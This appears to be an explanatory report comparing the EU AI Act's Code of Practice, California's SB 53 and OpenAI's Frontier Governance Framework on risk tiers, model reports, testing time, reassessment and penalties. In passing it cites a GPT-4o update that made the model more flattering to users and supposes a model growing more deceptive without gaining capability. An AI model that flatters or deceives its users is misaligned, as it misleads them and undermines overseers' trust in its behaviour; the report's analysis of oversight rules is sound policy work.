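- outline the safeguards that each tier would require
- estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far
- explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The developer chooses its own tiers and criteria but has to justify them. It may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for weak testing and for safeguards people might bypass.

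The duty to outline safeguards in advance addresses the problem OpenAI had with GPT-6 Astra, when it set out safeguards for the Critical level only after seeing the model's test results. The Code is weaker on timing because a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, and by then it will usually know most of the test results.

### The model report

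Before a release, the signatory must also write a model report. It contains the specification, the system prompt and all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let a reader check whether the grader's verdicts make sense.

The report must justify the decision to proceed and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might accept the risk of cyberattacks because its model loses track of any task longer than an hour. It would then list the ability to handle longer tasks as one of those conditions. If it later adds a memory tool that lets the model work for a day, it has already acknowledged in the report that its justification no longer holds.

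The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the report but does not approve the release. It normally gets access by the release date, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. If it considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report, with the detailed results, up to 15 business days after release, provided it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

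### What reopens the assessment

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

- Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer has materially changed the model.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
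- Better testing methods have appeared, or there is new reason to doubt the old tests.

The last example could include errors like those Epoch AI found in FrontierMath, if a company had relied on that test to accept a risk. When a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish a full new assessment before it releases the change. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

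The word "materially" is still open to interpretation. The GPT-4o update made the model more flattering to users, but flattery is not one of the four named risks. The closest is harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. A company could plausibly conclude that a more flattering model did not affect its justification, and release a similar update without a new assessment.

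The Code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on quick capability tests, apart from negligible or minor differences, and the developer must know of nothing else that materially raises the risk. The reference model must itself have had a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code, which makes it harder for a series of small updates to escape review. But the quick tests may miss changes in behaviour, and the second condition covers only what the developer knows about.

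### Why 20 business days?

The Code gives 20 business days as an example, not a fixed minimum, and the figure applies to the developer's own testers as well as outsiders. Both need time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and testing methods. According to the AEF-1 standard, which miclchen quotes, evaluators often need this long when a system is substantially new.

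A developer could reasonably allow less time to repeat an established test on a similar model. It would be harder to justify the three working days that AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable Claude model at the time. The Code also does not require testers to spend the 20 days on the final version, so a developer can count time spent on an earlier checkpoint.

Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model counts as similarly safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early. If they find none, they must treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

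### California: publish the framework and explain changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. As Mayer Brown (2025) explains, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year.

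If one of these large developers makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025), so a developer could decide that an amendment like Anthropic's May 2025 security change, which the company called minor, needs no justification.

All developers covered by the law must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version", according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists some of the report's contents, including the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and assessments of catastrophic risk. For models used only inside the company, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the assessments in confidence,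 according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

SB 53 makes the promises in a developer's safety framework enforceable, but the developer still writes them. A developer that promises to stop a release above a stated score can break the law by going ahead, but it could hardly break a promise only to "consider" the score. This gives developers some reason to write vague frameworks. The duty to publish counters this, because customers and critics can compare companies' frameworks.

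### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both sets of rules. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps for the EU. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. The new document also covers less extreme disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

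OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The top cyber tier nearly matches its Critical threshold. As in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not publish the test scores that indicate a new tier, and those scores alone do not settle the decision.

In two places OpenAI's public text is looser than the Code:

- **Harmful manipulation.** The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, and OpenAI has published none. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for political influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model at scale, but it still leaves a gap in the criteria.
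- **Six-monthly updates.** Under the Code, a signatory can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed". If a model became more deceptive without becoming more capable, the Code's exception would not apply, but OpenAI's could.

OpenAI separately promises to update a report if the basis for accepting a risk has been materially undermined, which should catch the worst cases. The full framework, which the AI Office can read, may also be stricter than the public summary. It should outline the safeguards for the top cyber tier, while the public summary does not list safeguards by tier. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI had described those safeguards to the AI Office before Astra approached that tier.

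OpenAI's legal staff oversee changes to the document, and material changes go to a committee of the board and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. The company promises to publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. Its senior managers and safety leaders can propose changes, and the process does not exclude people who have already seen the next model's results.

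### A late amendment under each regime

Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Neither SB 53 nor the Code existed yet. If SB 53 had applied and the change had counted as material, Anthropic would have had until 13 June, 22 days after the release, to publish and justify it.

Under the EU Code, the AI Office would have received the amended framework within five business days, by 21 May, leaving it one day to read the explanation before the release. The two-week deadline appears in the Code's rules for creating a framework, so it may not prevent a company from amending an existing one closer to a release.

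A device maker could not have acted so quickly, because it would have had to make a new submission to the FDA before releasing an update that failed the acceptance criteria in its plan.

| | FDA change plan | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The company proposes them and the FDA authorises them | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office | The developer |
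| Who can see an exception? | The FDA, because the company needs a new submission | The AI Office, which can ask for records of key decisions | Nobody outside has to be told, but ignoring the framework breaks the law |
| What is the penalty? | The FDA can seek seizure of the device or a court order against the company | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

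### Penalties and enforcement at the end of 2026

The EU fines are for breaking the Act, so a company that signs the Code and ignores part of it can still argue that it met its legal duties in another way. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, while California's would be less than an hour's revenue. According to the legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the California bill allowed $10 million, or 0.1% of that developer's annual revenue. For companies of this size, the fine is probably a weaker deterrent than a public finding that they broke their own safety rules.

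California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it. In the EU, the duties applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from Portugal's trade agency, puts the start of enforcement at August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for those already on the market when the duties took effect. The AI Office could therefore act on GPT-6 Astra from its release in September 2026, but it cannot act on Claude Opus 4 until August 2027.
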